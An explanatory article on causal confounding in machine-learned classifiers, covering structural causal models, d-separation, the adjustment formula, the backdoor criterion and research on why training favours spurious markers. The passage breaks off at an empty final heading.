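# Confounders in machine-learned classifiers: causal graphs, structural equations and backdoor paths

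## Structural equations, causal graphs and the backdoor criterion

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new cases, such as whether a chest scan shows pneumonia or an email is spam. Training picks up any pattern in the input that correlates with the label, whatever the reason for the correlation. Sometimes the reason is a confounder, a third variable that influences both the input and the label. Suppose one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, and its scanner prints a different tag in the corner of every image. The hospital is then a confounder, and a classifier can score well by reading the tag without detecting any disease.

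Confounding is a much older problem than machine learning. It affects anyone who tries to find out whether a treatment works using only records of people who did or did not choose it, and collecting more records of the same sort does not remove it. Over the twentieth century, geneticists, economists and computer scientists built a notation for the problem. Researchers can use it to write down the causal relationships they suspect, work out which associations those relationships would produce in data, and decide which variables to measure to remove the misleading associations.

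### Structural causal models

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, define a structural causal model as two sets of variables and a set of functions. The endogenous variables are those the model explains, and each has a function that sets its value from the values of other variables in the model. The exogenous variables, usually noise terms, have causes that the modeller has chosen to leave outside the model. Their values determine the value of every endogenous variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables.

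X is a direct cause of Y if X appears in the function for Y. More broadly, X causes Y if a chain of direct causes of any length leads from X to Y.

One of the book's examples concerns a single city. Let C be the day's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, X the number of sales at a local ice cream shop, and Y the number of violent crimes that day. A possible model is:

```
C = N_C
X = 4C + N_X
Y = C/10 + N_Y
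```

The three N terms are exogenous and independent of one another. N_X, for instance, covers everything other than temperature that affects sales, such as a school holiday. The equals sign represents causation in one direction only. Temperature determines sales, up to noise. The second line could be rearranged to give C in terms of X, but buying ice cream does not change the temperature.

Every such model has a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

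```
N_X → X ← C → Y ← N_Y
          ↑
         N_C
```

Most authors omit the noise terms and write X ← C → Y. The graphs in this literature are nearly always acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows are its descendants.

The graph holds less information than the equations, since the arrow from C to X does not record the factor of 4. This is convenient in practice because people often know that one thing affects another but would hesitate to put a number on it. The strong assumptions in a graph are its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from X to Y means assuming that ice cream sales have no direct effect on crime, for any shop on any day.

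The geneticist Sewall Wright used diagrams of this sort in "Correlation and Causation" (1921), which set out the method of path coefficients for measuring the influence along each arrow. Wright was clear that correlations alone were not enough. The method combined them with what the investigator already knew about causes, and where that knowledge was uncertain, it could only trace the consequences of a hypothesis. Wright's equations were linear. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in "Causal diagrams for empirical research" (Biometrika, 1995), allowed the functions any form and the noise terms any distribution, which is why the modern versions of these tools apply to images and text as readily as to crop yields.

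### Chains, forks and colliders

A path is any sequence of arrows joined end to end, regardless of their direction. Whether association passes along a path depends on the directions of the arrows at each junction and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on temperature, for example, means looking only at days with the same temperature.

The ice cream example is a fork, X ← C → Y. Each extra degree brings four more sales and a tenth of a crime, so if only temperature affected sales, forty more sales would go along with one more crime. Other influences on sales reduce this slope to 0.4·Var(C) / (16·Var(C) + Var(N_X)), which is still positive. Conditioning on the middle variable of a fork blocks the path. Among days when it is 80 degrees, sales vary only because of N_X and crimes only because of N_Y, and since these are independent, sales and crimes are no longer associated.

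A chain, A → B → D, behaves the same way. Pearl and colleagues give the example of amateur runners. Hours at work reduce hours of training (training = 84 − work + noise), and training determines race time (time = 100/training + noise). Work hours and race times are associated across all runners, but among runners who trained for the same number of hours, work hours don't help predict race time.

The collider, A → B ← D, reverses the pattern. The path is blocked by default, and conditioning on B opens it. Suppose we toss two fair coins and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but if we know the bell rang, the chance that the first coin landed heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin landed heads, the chance drops back to 1/2, and if the second landed tails, the first certainly landed heads. The coins are therefore dependent given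 the bell, though neither affects the other and they share no cause.

Conditioning on anything downstream of the collider has the same effect, but weaker. Suppose we don't hear the bell ourselves and rely on a witness, who always reports a ring when the bell rings and reports one half the time when it doesn't. Given such a report, the first coin shows heads with probability 4/7, and learning that the second coin landed heads lowers this to 1/2.

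Colliders matter when assembling a dataset because choosing which cases to include is a form of conditioning. Suppose a college awards scholarships for either musical talent or very high grades, and the two are unrelated among students at large. Among scholarship holders, the unmusical students will tend to have higher grades than the musical ones. Epidemiologists call this selection bias or Berkson's paradox.

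Put together, the rule is this. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A single blockage anywhere on a path blocks the whole path. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z in any dataset the model could generate, whatever its functions are. This is called d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". If at least one path is open, the two variables will almost always be associated. Exceptions require exact numerical coincidences, which Pearl and colleagues consider safe to ignore in practice.

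Data can refute a graph because d-separation predicts independencies. If a graph implies that A and D are independent given B, and the records show otherwise, the graph is wrong, and the failed prediction also shows where the error is. But data usually cannot identify a single correct graph. The chain A → B → D, the reversed chain A ← B ← D and the fork A ← B → D all imply the same single independence, so no amount of data on these three variables can distinguish them. The claim that a variable is a confounder, meaning a common cause rather than, say, an intermediate step, therefore rests partly on knowledge from outside the dataset.

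### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In a structural causal model, do(X = x) means deleting the equation for X, writing X = x in its place, and leaving every other equation as it was. If the city closes all its ice cream shops, the model becomes:

```
C = N_C
X = 0
Y = C/10 + N_Y
```

In the graph, the arrow from C into X disappears. Nothing in the equation for Y has changed, and X does not appear in it, so the distribution of crime is the same as before. The notation separates two quantities that ordinary probability has no means of telling apart:

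- P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of crime on days when sales happened to be x. It changes with x, because low sales are a sign of a cold day.
- P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of crime if sales were held at x every day. Here it is the same for every x.

A classifier, which is itself a function of X, learns from the first of these in ordinary training.

Pearl credits the economists Strotz and Wold with proposing, in 1960, that an intervention be represented by deleting an equation. The 1995 paper used the notation set(x), where later work uses do(x). Deleting the equation for X assumes that the outside action directly changes only X. The book's chapter *The Effects of Interventions* gives the example of a patient who has to take a drug against religious objections. Recovery in that case may well differ from recovery after an ordinary prescription, and a model would need an extra arrow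 to allow for the difference.

### The adjustment formula

In the ice cream example, the whole association is spurious. Usually an association is partly a real effect and partly spurious, and the two parts have to be separated. The book's main illustration is a made-up study of 700 patients, half of whom chose to take a new drug.

| Recovered | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
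| Women | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Men did better with the drug. So did women. Taken together, patients did worse with it. This is Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who published a version in 1951. The story that goes with the numbers is that oestrogen lowers the chance of recovery whether or not a patient takes the drug, and that women chose the drug far more often than men. Gender is then a confounder, which makes the graph

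```
X ← C → Y,  together with  X → Y
```

with C for gender, X for the drug and Y for recovery.

The question for a doctor is what would happen if everybody took the drug, compared with what would happen if nobody did. That is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) against P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), and no one ran either experiment. The graph still allows a calculation. Write P_m for probabilities in the altered model, where someone has fixed X and the arrow from C to X is gone. Three facts connect P_m to the data:

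- The proportion of men and women is the same as before, P_m(C) = P(C), because the equation for C is untouched.
- Recovery depends on drug and gender exactly as before, P_m(Y | X, C) = P(Y | X, C), because the equation for Y is untouched.
- Gender and drug are now independent, P_m(C | X) = P_m(C), because the only open path between them was the arrow that has gone.

Splitting P_m(Y | X) by gender and substituting these three facts gives the adjustment formula:

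```
P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_c P(Y = y | X = x, C = c) · P(C = c)
```

Everything on the right comes from the table. Of the 700 patients, 357 are men (51%) and 343 are women (49%), so

```
drug:     (81/87)(0.51)   + (192/263)(0.49) = 0.833
no drug:  (234/270)(0.51) + (55/80)(0.49)   = 0.779
```

The drug raises the recovery rate by about 5.4 percentage points, where the pooled figures had it lowering the rate by 4.6. (The chapter itself arrives at a gain of 5.0 points, because it starts from the rounded percentages.)

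It helps to see exactly where the pooled figure goes wrong. Ordinary conditioning also averages over men and women, but with different weights:

```
P(Y = y | X = x) = Σ_c P(Y = y | X = x, C = c) · P(C = c | X = x)
```

Only the last factor changes. Women make up 75% of the patients who took the drug and 23% of those who did not. So pooling the data compares a mostly female group with a mostly male one, and the roughly ten-point gap between the two answers comes entirely from who is in each group.

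Reweighting the patients gives the same result as the adjustment formula. Each patient's contribution is divided by the probability that someone of that gender would make the same choice about the drug. Only 87 of the 357 men took the drug, so each of them counts 4.1 times, while each woman who took it counts 1.3 times. The 81 men and 192 women who recovered then stand for about 583 people out of 700, which is 83.3% again. Both methods require every relevant combination of gender and drug choice to occur in the data, a condition called positivity. If no man had taken the drug, there would be nobody to weight up, and the formula would need a recovery rate that the data do not contain. Randomised experiments need no adjustment, because assigning the drug by coin flip removes the arrow from C to X.

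Splitting the data is not always safer, as Pearl and colleagues show by keeping the numbers and changing the story. They swap the two column headings and let the rows be patients with low and high blood pressure at the end of the study instead of men and women. Now 83% of patients recover with the drug and 78% without it, while within each blood pressure group the drug looks harmful. In this version the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure and also has a toxic effect. The arrow runs from the drug to blood pressure and nothing points into the drug, so the pooled comparison is correct. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would leave out the benefit of lowering it and count only the toxicity. The same numbers therefore require splitting in the first story and pooling in the second, because the arrow between the drug and the grouping variable points in opposite directions. Pearl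 (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, concludes that causal rather than statistical considerations have to settle such cases.

### The backdoor criterion

Adjusting for all the parents of X always works, by the same argument as for gender. Often, though, somebody failed to measure one of the parents. The example that opens Pearl's 1995 paper is of this type: farmers decide for themselves which plots to fumigate, and they decide by last year's eelworm population, which nobody recorded. The backdoor criterion is a test for whether some other set of variables will serve. A set Z satisfies it, for the effect of X on Y, if

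1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Paths of the second sort are called backdoor paths because, as Pearl puts it, they enter X "through the back door". The term is unrelated to the "backdoor" that an attacker plants in a model so that a secret trigger changes its behaviour. If Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, the adjustment formula holds with Z in place of C.

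The adjustment set must block every backdoor path because these paths carry association that is not an effect of X. It must exclude descendants of X for two reasons. Directed paths from X to Y carry the effect itself, so conditioning on a variable along them, such as blood pressure, removes part of what the analyst wants to measure. A descendant of X can also be a collider, or lie downstream of one, and conditioning on it then creates an association that was not there before.

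In a hypothetical drug study, socioeconomic status U influences both a patient's weight W and the decision to take the drug X, and weight influences recovery Y. The backdoor path is X ← U → W → Y. Nobody recorded status, but weight is on the path and is not a descendant of the drug, so adjusting for weight alone is enough to remove the confounding. If the researchers had recorded both, adjusting for either would have to give the same answer, and a clear disagreement would mean that the graph is wrong.

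Choosing the set is not always so simple. Consider a graph with these arrows:

```
E → X,  E → C,  A → C,  A → Y,  C → X,  C → Y,  X → Y
```

C is a common cause of X and Y, so the analyst must condition on it to block X ← C → Y. But C is also a collider on the path X ← E → C ← A → Y, so conditioning on it opens that path. Conditioning on E or A as well blocks it again. Adjusting for C alone leaves a bias that may not be visible in the data. Adjusting for E and A without C also leaves a bias, because X ← C → Y stays open.

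The backdoor criterion is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Shpitser and colleagues proved a more general version in 2010, and *Covariate Adjustment, Do-Calculus, and Equivalence* (Sprungk, 2024) sets it out. The general version excludes from Z only the descendants of variables, other than X, on a causal path from X to Y, and it requires Z to block every non-causal path. If a drug harmlessly tints some patients' fingernails, the backdoor criterion forbids adjusting for the tint and the general one permits it. The general version is also necessary, meaning that for any set that fails it, adjusting for that set gives the wrong answer in some model with the same graph. The original is enough for most practical purposes, and it is the one people use. Pearl's book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009) became the standard account of the framework. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research*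 (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) had already brought the diagrams into medicine as a way of deciding which variables a study must measure. Machine-learning researchers now use the same formula. For instance, *All-in-One Image Restoration via Causal-Deconfounding Wavelet-Disentangled Prompt Network* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that clean up rain-streaked or blurred photographs.

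Sometimes no set of measured variables satisfies the backdoor criterion. For years the tobacco industry argued that a gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If X is smoking, Y is lung cancer and U is that gene, the graph contains the backdoor path X ← U → Y, and U is unmeasured. The effect of smoking is then not identifiable from smoking and cancer records alone, meaning that two sets of equations with the same graph can produce the same observable frequencies but different cancer rates if people stopped smoking. Measuring tar in the lungs can make the effect identifiable under further assumptions, by what Pearl calls the front-door criterion.

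## How a confounder reaches a classifier's prediction

The backdoor criterion was designed for estimating the effect of one variable on another, whereas a classifier predicts the label Y from the input X. To see how a confounder affects the prediction, it helps to add the classifier to the structural causal model as another equation. Its prediction Ŷ is a function of X alone, so X is the only parent of Ŷ in the graph.

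Take the pneumonia scans again. Y is whether the patient has pneumonia and C is the hospital. The input X has two parts that matter: S, a visible sign in the lungs, and M, the tag the scanner prints in the corner. The arrows are

```
C → Y,  C → M,  Y → S,  S → Ŷ,  M → Ŷ
```

When people speak of "the confounding path" in a classifier, they may mean any of three different paths in this graph.

The directed path C → M → Ŷ carries an effect in the sense of the do-operator. Printing the other hospital's tag on a scan changes the prediction even though the patient has not changed.

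The path Y ← C → M → Ŷ is a backdoor path from the label to the prediction because it begins with an arrow into Y. It makes predictions agree with labels more often than the lung sign can account for, so a confounded classifier scores well on held-out scans from the same two hospitals.

The path M ← C → Y is a backdoor path from the input to the label, or X ← C → Y if we treat the input as a single variable. It exists in the data before any classifier is trained, and it makes the tag M useful for predicting the label Y.

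Both paths that end in M → Ŷ exist only if the classifier has learned to use the tag. If it hasn't, M ← C → Y still remains in the data. The hospital also affects the prediction through C → Y → S → Ŷ, and this path should not be removed. A classifier that uses only the lung sign will still flag more patients at the hospital that has more pneumonia, so a difference in predictions between hospitals does not show that the classifier is using the tag.

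The direct way to find out whether a classifier uses the tag is to edit the tag and leave the rest of the scan unchanged. Heat maps that mark the "important" pixels of an image are a poor substitute. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested them on networks trained to tell cats from dogs, using photographs stamped with a faint watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on photographs with the same pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. But all five heat-map methods highlighted the watermark whichever set the network was trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained over 45%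 of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

### Which way the arrow runs between input and label

The graph above has an arrow from the disease to the image. In other tasks, the arrow runs from the input to the label. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) called a prediction task causal if it predicts an effect from its cause, and anti-causal if it predicts a cause from its effect. Recognising handwritten digits is anti-causal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movements that produce the image.

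If a mechanism in nature is independent of the distribution of its inputs, so that either can change without the other, then a new mix of inputs leaves P(Y | X) unchanged in a causal task, where the input X causes the label Y. In an anti-causal task, where Y causes X, the stable quantity is P(X | Y). P(Y | X), which a classifier learns, then changes whenever the label becomes more or less common.

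The causal direction between image and label depends on how the labels were produced, so the same images can belong to either kind of task. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. If photographs of skin lesions are labelled by biopsy, editing a photograph would not have changed its label, so the task is anti-causal. If a dermatologist labelled the photographs "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking at them, editing might well have changed the labels, so the task is causal. Outlining brain tumours on scans is also causal when radiologists draw the training outlines, and a model trained on them learns to copy how radiologists draw rather than to find the true extent of the tumour. Labels taken from written radiology reports are harder to place,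 because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the scan.

Text works the same way. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two uses of online reviews. Readers read a review before voting on whether it is helpful, so the text causes the votes. A star rating reflects an opinion the reviewer held before writing, and that opinion shaped the text.

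For the pneumonia scans, whether the tag helps predict the label depends on the direction of the arrow between the lung sign S and the label Y. Suppose the labels come from a laboratory test. Then the path M ← C → Y stays open when we hold S fixed, since S isn't on that path. Unless the sign reveals the disease perfectly, the tag adds information and the most accurate classifier uses it. Suppose instead that annotators labelled the scans by looking only at the lung sign. The hospital with more pneumonia still produces more scans with the sign, but the path from tag to label is now M ← C → S → Y, and holding S fixed blocks it. The most accurate classifier then ignores the tag. If the annotators knew which hospital each scan came from and let that influence their labels, there is also an arrow C → Y and the tag is useful again.

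The causal direction also affects what "removing the confounding" could mean. With laboratory labels, the image has no effect on the disease, because editing a scan does not change whether the patient has pneumonia. P(Y | do(X)) is therefore the overall rate of pneumonia for every scan, which is useless as a diagnosis. Adjusting for the hospital would not return that rate, because the arrow Y → S is itself a backdoor path from the input to the label, and holding the hospital fixed does not block it. The goal in that setting is a prediction that depends on the disease only through S.

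### The hospital example in numbers

Suppose the labels come from a laboratory test, and

- half the scans come from each hospital, P(C=1) = 0.5
- 90% of patients at hospital 1 have pneumonia, and 10% at hospital 0
- the tag always identifies the hospital, M = C
- the lung sign matches the true label 80% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike, at both hospitals

Given the label, the sign does not depend on the hospital, so Bayes' rule in odds form is easy to apply. The odds of pneumonia before looking at the lungs are 9 to 1 at hospital 1 and 1 to 9 at hospital 0. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and not seeing it divides them by 4. The odds in the four cases are therefore 36, 9/4, 4/9 and 1/36, which gives these probabilities of pneumonia:

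| | Tag of hospital 1 (M=1) | Tag of hospital 0 (M=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present (S=1) | 36/37 (97%) | 4/13 (31%) |
| Sign absent (S=0) | 9/13 (69%) | 1/37 (3%) |

The most accurate classifier predicts pneumonia whenever the probability is above one half, which means for everyone at hospital 1 and nobody at hospital 0. The lung sign never changes the decision, because a factor of 4 is too small to reverse odds of 9. Following the tag is right 90% of the time, while following the sign is right 80% of the time. Ordinary training optimizes accuracy, so the classifier that follows M is its correct result.

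If the classifier reports probabilities, the lung sign does have some effect, because it ranks patients within each hospital. The table then gives an AUROC of 0.95 over all patients but 0.80 within either hospital, the same as the lung sign alone.

Comparing patients who have pneumonia with patients we give pneumonia to shows how much of the performance comes through Y ← C → M → Ŷ. The classifier that follows the tag flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia. If we could give pneumonia to a random patient, the tag would stay the same and the classifier would flag that patient with probability 0.5. So P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1) is 0.9, but P(Ŷ=1 | do(Y=1)) is 0.5, the same as P(Ŷ=1 | do(Y=0)), which means the disease has no effect on the predictions even though the two are strongly correlated. For a classifier that follows the lung sign, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1) and P(Ŷ=1 | do(Y=1)) are both 0.8.

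### Selection can produce the same data

An association between tag and disease can also arise without a common cause, through the way the data were selected. If inclusion in the dataset depends on both the label and some feature of the input, using only the included examples conditions on a collider, as in the scholarship example. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection of reviews limited to films with at least 100 of them. If most romantic comedies reach that number but horror films do so only when they are excellent, genre predicts the score within the collection even if it does not in general. Castro and colleagues point out a similar selection effect in medical data. Doctors refer a skin lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels leaves out the lesions that looked harmless.

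This kind of selection can reproduce the hospital numbers exactly. Suppose 50% of patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and a curator keeps every sick patient from hospital 1, every healthy patient from hospital 0, and one in nine of the rest. In the resulting dataset, 90% of the patients from hospital 1 and 10% of those from hospital 0 are sick, and the lung sign is still right 80% of the time. Every probability in the table above is the same, so training produces the same classifier, and no statistical test on the dataset could show which process produced it.

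If selection produced the association between the tag and pneumonia, the association doesn't exist among patients at large, and drawing a sample without the curator's rule removes it. Under confounding, the hospitals have different pneumonia rates, so even a random sample of their patients shows the association in full.

### How much weight the marker gets

In the hospital example the classifier's decisions follow one feature or the other. With continuous variables the best predictor mixes them, and we can calculate in what proportion. Let U be an unmeasured confounder with variance 1, and let

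```
Y = γU + noise       (noise chosen so that Y has variance 1)
S = Y + noise        (noise variance σ²)
M = U + noise        (noise variance τ²)
```

with all noise terms independent. The number γ measures how strongly the confounder affects the label, σ² how blurred the signal is, and τ² how imperfectly the marker records the confounder.

Least squares needs only the variances and covariances. Wright's method of path coefficients gives the covariances: multiply the coefficients along each unblocked path and add up the paths. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, uses it to split the covariance between a symptom and the severity of a disease into a part due to the disease and a part due to the backdoor path through age, and notes that a learner exploits the total. The split is not special to straight-line relationships,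 as Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models*, showed by deriving a version for functions of any form. Here there is one path for each pair:

- Cov(S, Y) = 1, from Y → S
- Cov(M, Y) = γ, from M ← U → Y
- Cov(S, M) = γ, from S ← Y ← U → M

The predictor Ŷ = aS + bM with the smallest average squared error satisfies

```
a(1 + σ²) + bγ = 1
aγ + b(1 + τ²) = γ
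```

and solving for b, the weight on the marker, gives

```
b = γσ² / ((1 + σ²)(1 + τ²) − γ²)
```

The denominator is positive unless S and M are exact copies of each other. The marker's weight is zero only if γ = 0 (no confounding) or σ² = 0 (a noiseless signal). The weight grows as the signal gets noisier, so a blurrier scanner makes the classifier rely more on the tag, even though the blur has no connection with the tag. Setting γ = 0.8, τ² = 0 and σ² = 16/9 matches the correlations in the hospital example and gives the marker a weight of 0.67 and the signal 0.17.

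A nonzero weight does not prove confounding, though. Suppose γ = 0, so the marker is unrelated to the label, but it interferes with the signal, as when a watermark darkens part of the lung. Then S = Y + kM + noise. The best predictor subtracts the interference, which gives M a weight of −k/(1 + σ²) if M is measured exactly. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. Using it improves predictions without making them depend on a confounder.

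Preferring small weights has the same effect as blurring the signal. Many training procedures add a penalty λ(a² + b²) to the error, known as ridge regularisation. This adds λ to each variance in the two equations, so the weight on the marker becomes

```
b = γ(σ² + λ) / ((1 + σ² + λ)(1 + τ² + λ) − γ²)
```

which is above zero for positive γ even when the signal is perfect. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved the corresponding result for regression with many features, where the label depends only on the features of interest plus noise. Without a penalty the fitted model on average learns nothing from the spurious features. With one it does, and the penalty that minimises error on new data of the same kind lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and rising. Someone who tunes the penalty for accuracy will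 therefore accept some of it.

### Why training may favour the marker even when the signal is enough

According to the formula, the marker should not affect the prediction when the signal has no noise. Many familiar tasks have such a signal. For example, a bird's shape in a photograph determines its species, and the background adds no information. Networks still rely on backgrounds because of how gradient descent, the standard training method, moves from its starting point towards a solution.

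The simplest case comes from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). The label is +1 or −1. The signal equals the label, and the marker is +B or −B, matching the label's sign with probability p. At the start of training all examples count equally, and the first step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's average product with the label. This average is 1 for the signal and (2p − 1)B for the marker. With p = 0.9, as in the hospital example, the marker gets the larger update if B exceeds 1.25. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also compares strength times correlation to determine when a linear model learns the marker faster, and its simulations agree with this condition.

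This early push should wear off. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on the usual classification loss converges to the max-margin classifier. The margin of an example is the label times the model's output, so it is positive when the model is right and larger when the model is more confident. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the four-point example it puts no weight on the marker, since any such weight would lower the margin of the examples where marker and label disagree. But convergence is very slow. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the marker's share of the output falls in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is training time, so halving it means roughly squaring the time. The stronger the correlation, the larger the share at any given time. They call this effect statistical skew.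 To isolate it in neural networks, they took images with no correlation between label and marker and duplicated those in which the two agreed until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplication added no new images, so it left the max-margin solution unchanged, but the networks relied more on the marker.

Real images have a further problem that persists however long training lasts. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more images takes larger weights, presumably because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the marker for the majority of images, where it agrees with the label, and using the signal mainly to fit the minority where it doesn't. If r is the size of the weights needed to separate that minority divided by the size needed to separate all the images, then for B = 1 the weight on the marker is at least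 1 − 2√r. With r = 0.04 it is at least 0.6. An example with a margin of 1 when the marker agrees with its label would then lose at least 1.2 if the marker flipped, and the classifier would get it wrong. In their linear tasks, removing both this geometric skew and the statistical one stops the classifier from relying on the marker.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a classifier can rely on a marker even when another input predicts the label perfectly. Their inputs had 300 dimensions: a perfect signal, a marker that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and 298 dimensions of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, and its training loss fell to around one billionth. When the marker's correlation was reversed in new data, accuracy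 was below 40%, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model used the marker for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Because the marker is large, a small weight on it is enough. Memorising also takes only small weights when the noise has many dimensions, because weights fitted to the noise of a few examples raise those examples' margins a lot and barely affect the others. The paper's theorem requires the exceptions to be few, the marker to be large and the noise to have enough dimensions. It does not require more parameters than examples, the condition to which many earlier explanations attributed the problem.

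Puli and colleagues concluded that the preference for large margins was the cause. In their setting, a classifier that gives every example the same margin has to use the signal alone, so they designed loss functions that stop rewarding margins beyond a threshold. These reduced reliance on markers in image and text tasks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are not the whole cause. They analysed linear networks on clustered data, with most examples in clusters defined by the marker, and found that the marker could still dominate when the loss controlled the margins. The result depended on how much the examples scattered around the centre of each cluster. Larger clusters have more influence over the boundary when there is scatter, but their size has no effect when there is almost none. Scatter thus plays a role similar to that of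 σ² in the least-squares formula, which suggests that many tasks that look noiseless to a person are slightly noisy to a model. The two accounts are compatible, since Lim and colleagues claim only that margins are not the sole major cause. Both rest mainly on proofs for linear models.

In nonlinear networks, the form of a feature matters too. Researchers distinguish a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a network relied on a feature that predicted the label 80% of the time instead of one that predicted it 90% of the time, because the more predictive feature required combining several inputs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It found that the background was more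 available to image classifiers than the bird, and that manipulating the background's availability changed how much they relied on it. Availability has no agreed definition. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several candidates, including whether a linear probe can read the feature from an untrained network and how short a program would compute it. If availability were measured by which features networks end up using, it would be circular to use it to explain why they use those features.

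LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoid that difficulty by fixing the two features in advance. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is any use alone, while a third input agrees with the label in all but a small share of cases. They proved what happens in a network with one hidden layer:

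1. The marker gets a head start. Both features grow by a constant factor per step, but the marker's growth also has a constant push that is much larger.
2. Once the marker classifies the majority confidently, those examples produce almost no error. The gradient that would have taught the network the signal shrinks with the error, and signal learning stalls.

As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the marker and label agree and 0% where they disagree, even when there is enough data to learn the signal without the marker. The proof assumes that the share of disagreeing cases shrinks towards zero. In simulations where that share was fixed and large enough, some neurons learned the signal later in training, while others kept the marker.

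The choice of training algorithm can also change the outcome. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent learns features roughly one at a time, strongest first, while Muon, a newer algorithm, learns them together. Gradient descent relied on the pixel less than Muon did when the pixel was faint, and more when it was bright. In a synthetic task in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), gradient descent learned the spurious feature early and kept it, while Adam, another common algorithm, learned it early and then dropped it for the signal. Neither result supports a general rule about which algorithm is safer.

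More data can help in these tasks. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner uses a complex feature only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the length of the feature's own description. The reduction grows with the number of examples while the feature's description stays the same length, so a learner should begin with simple shortcuts and switch to complex features as the data grow. The networks tested in the paper followed that order. The learner switches only if the complex feature predicts the labels better than the shortcut does. In the hospital example it predicts them worse, so a classifier trained on a million scans would still follow the tag.

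## When relying on a confounder is a mistake

If the two hospitals install the classifier that follows the tag, and their patients and scanners stay the same, no other function of the scan is more accurate. Blacking out the tag would raise the error rate from 10% to 20%. Doctors reason in a similar way, and one who works where nine in ten patients have pneumonia would be wrong to ignore that rate.

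However, the same classifier gives every patient at hospital 1 the same answer, so it can't help a doctor there decide whom to treat. The version that outputs probabilities does rank patients, but it is easy to misuse. It gives a patient at hospital 1 without the lung sign a 69% probability of pneumonia. A doctor who thinks this figure is based only on the lungs, and then factors in the hospital's high rate of pneumonia, counts the hospital twice and arrives at 95%.

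### Bias needs a target

An estimate is biased if it differs on average from the quantity it is supposed to estimate. The confounded classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia given the scan, among patients like those in the training data. With enough data, its estimate of that probability is unbiased, so anyone who calls the classifier biased must mean that it is supposed to estimate a different quantity.

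That quantity might be a causal effect, such as how much the disease would change if somebody changed the input. It might also be accuracy in another setting, such as at a third hospital, or the strength of the evidence in the lungs. The lung sign alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, so a paper reporting that scans reveal pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.95 would be wrong about the lungs, even if the classifier kept scoring 0.95 at these two hospitals.

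Whether a variable is a confounder depends on the target, and people can change the target without noticing. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict age in years from molecular measurements, such as chemical marks on DNA. An earlier study had called gender a confounder in this task. But gender does not cause age in years, which is elapsed time, so it cannot be a common cause of age and the measurements. The term makes more sense when people treat the prediction as a "biological age", a hidden state of the body that genes, sex and environment may influence, though the models were not trained to predict it. The paper recommends speaking of confounder mitigation only where there is an explicit causal quantity to estimate.

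### How much the association can weaken

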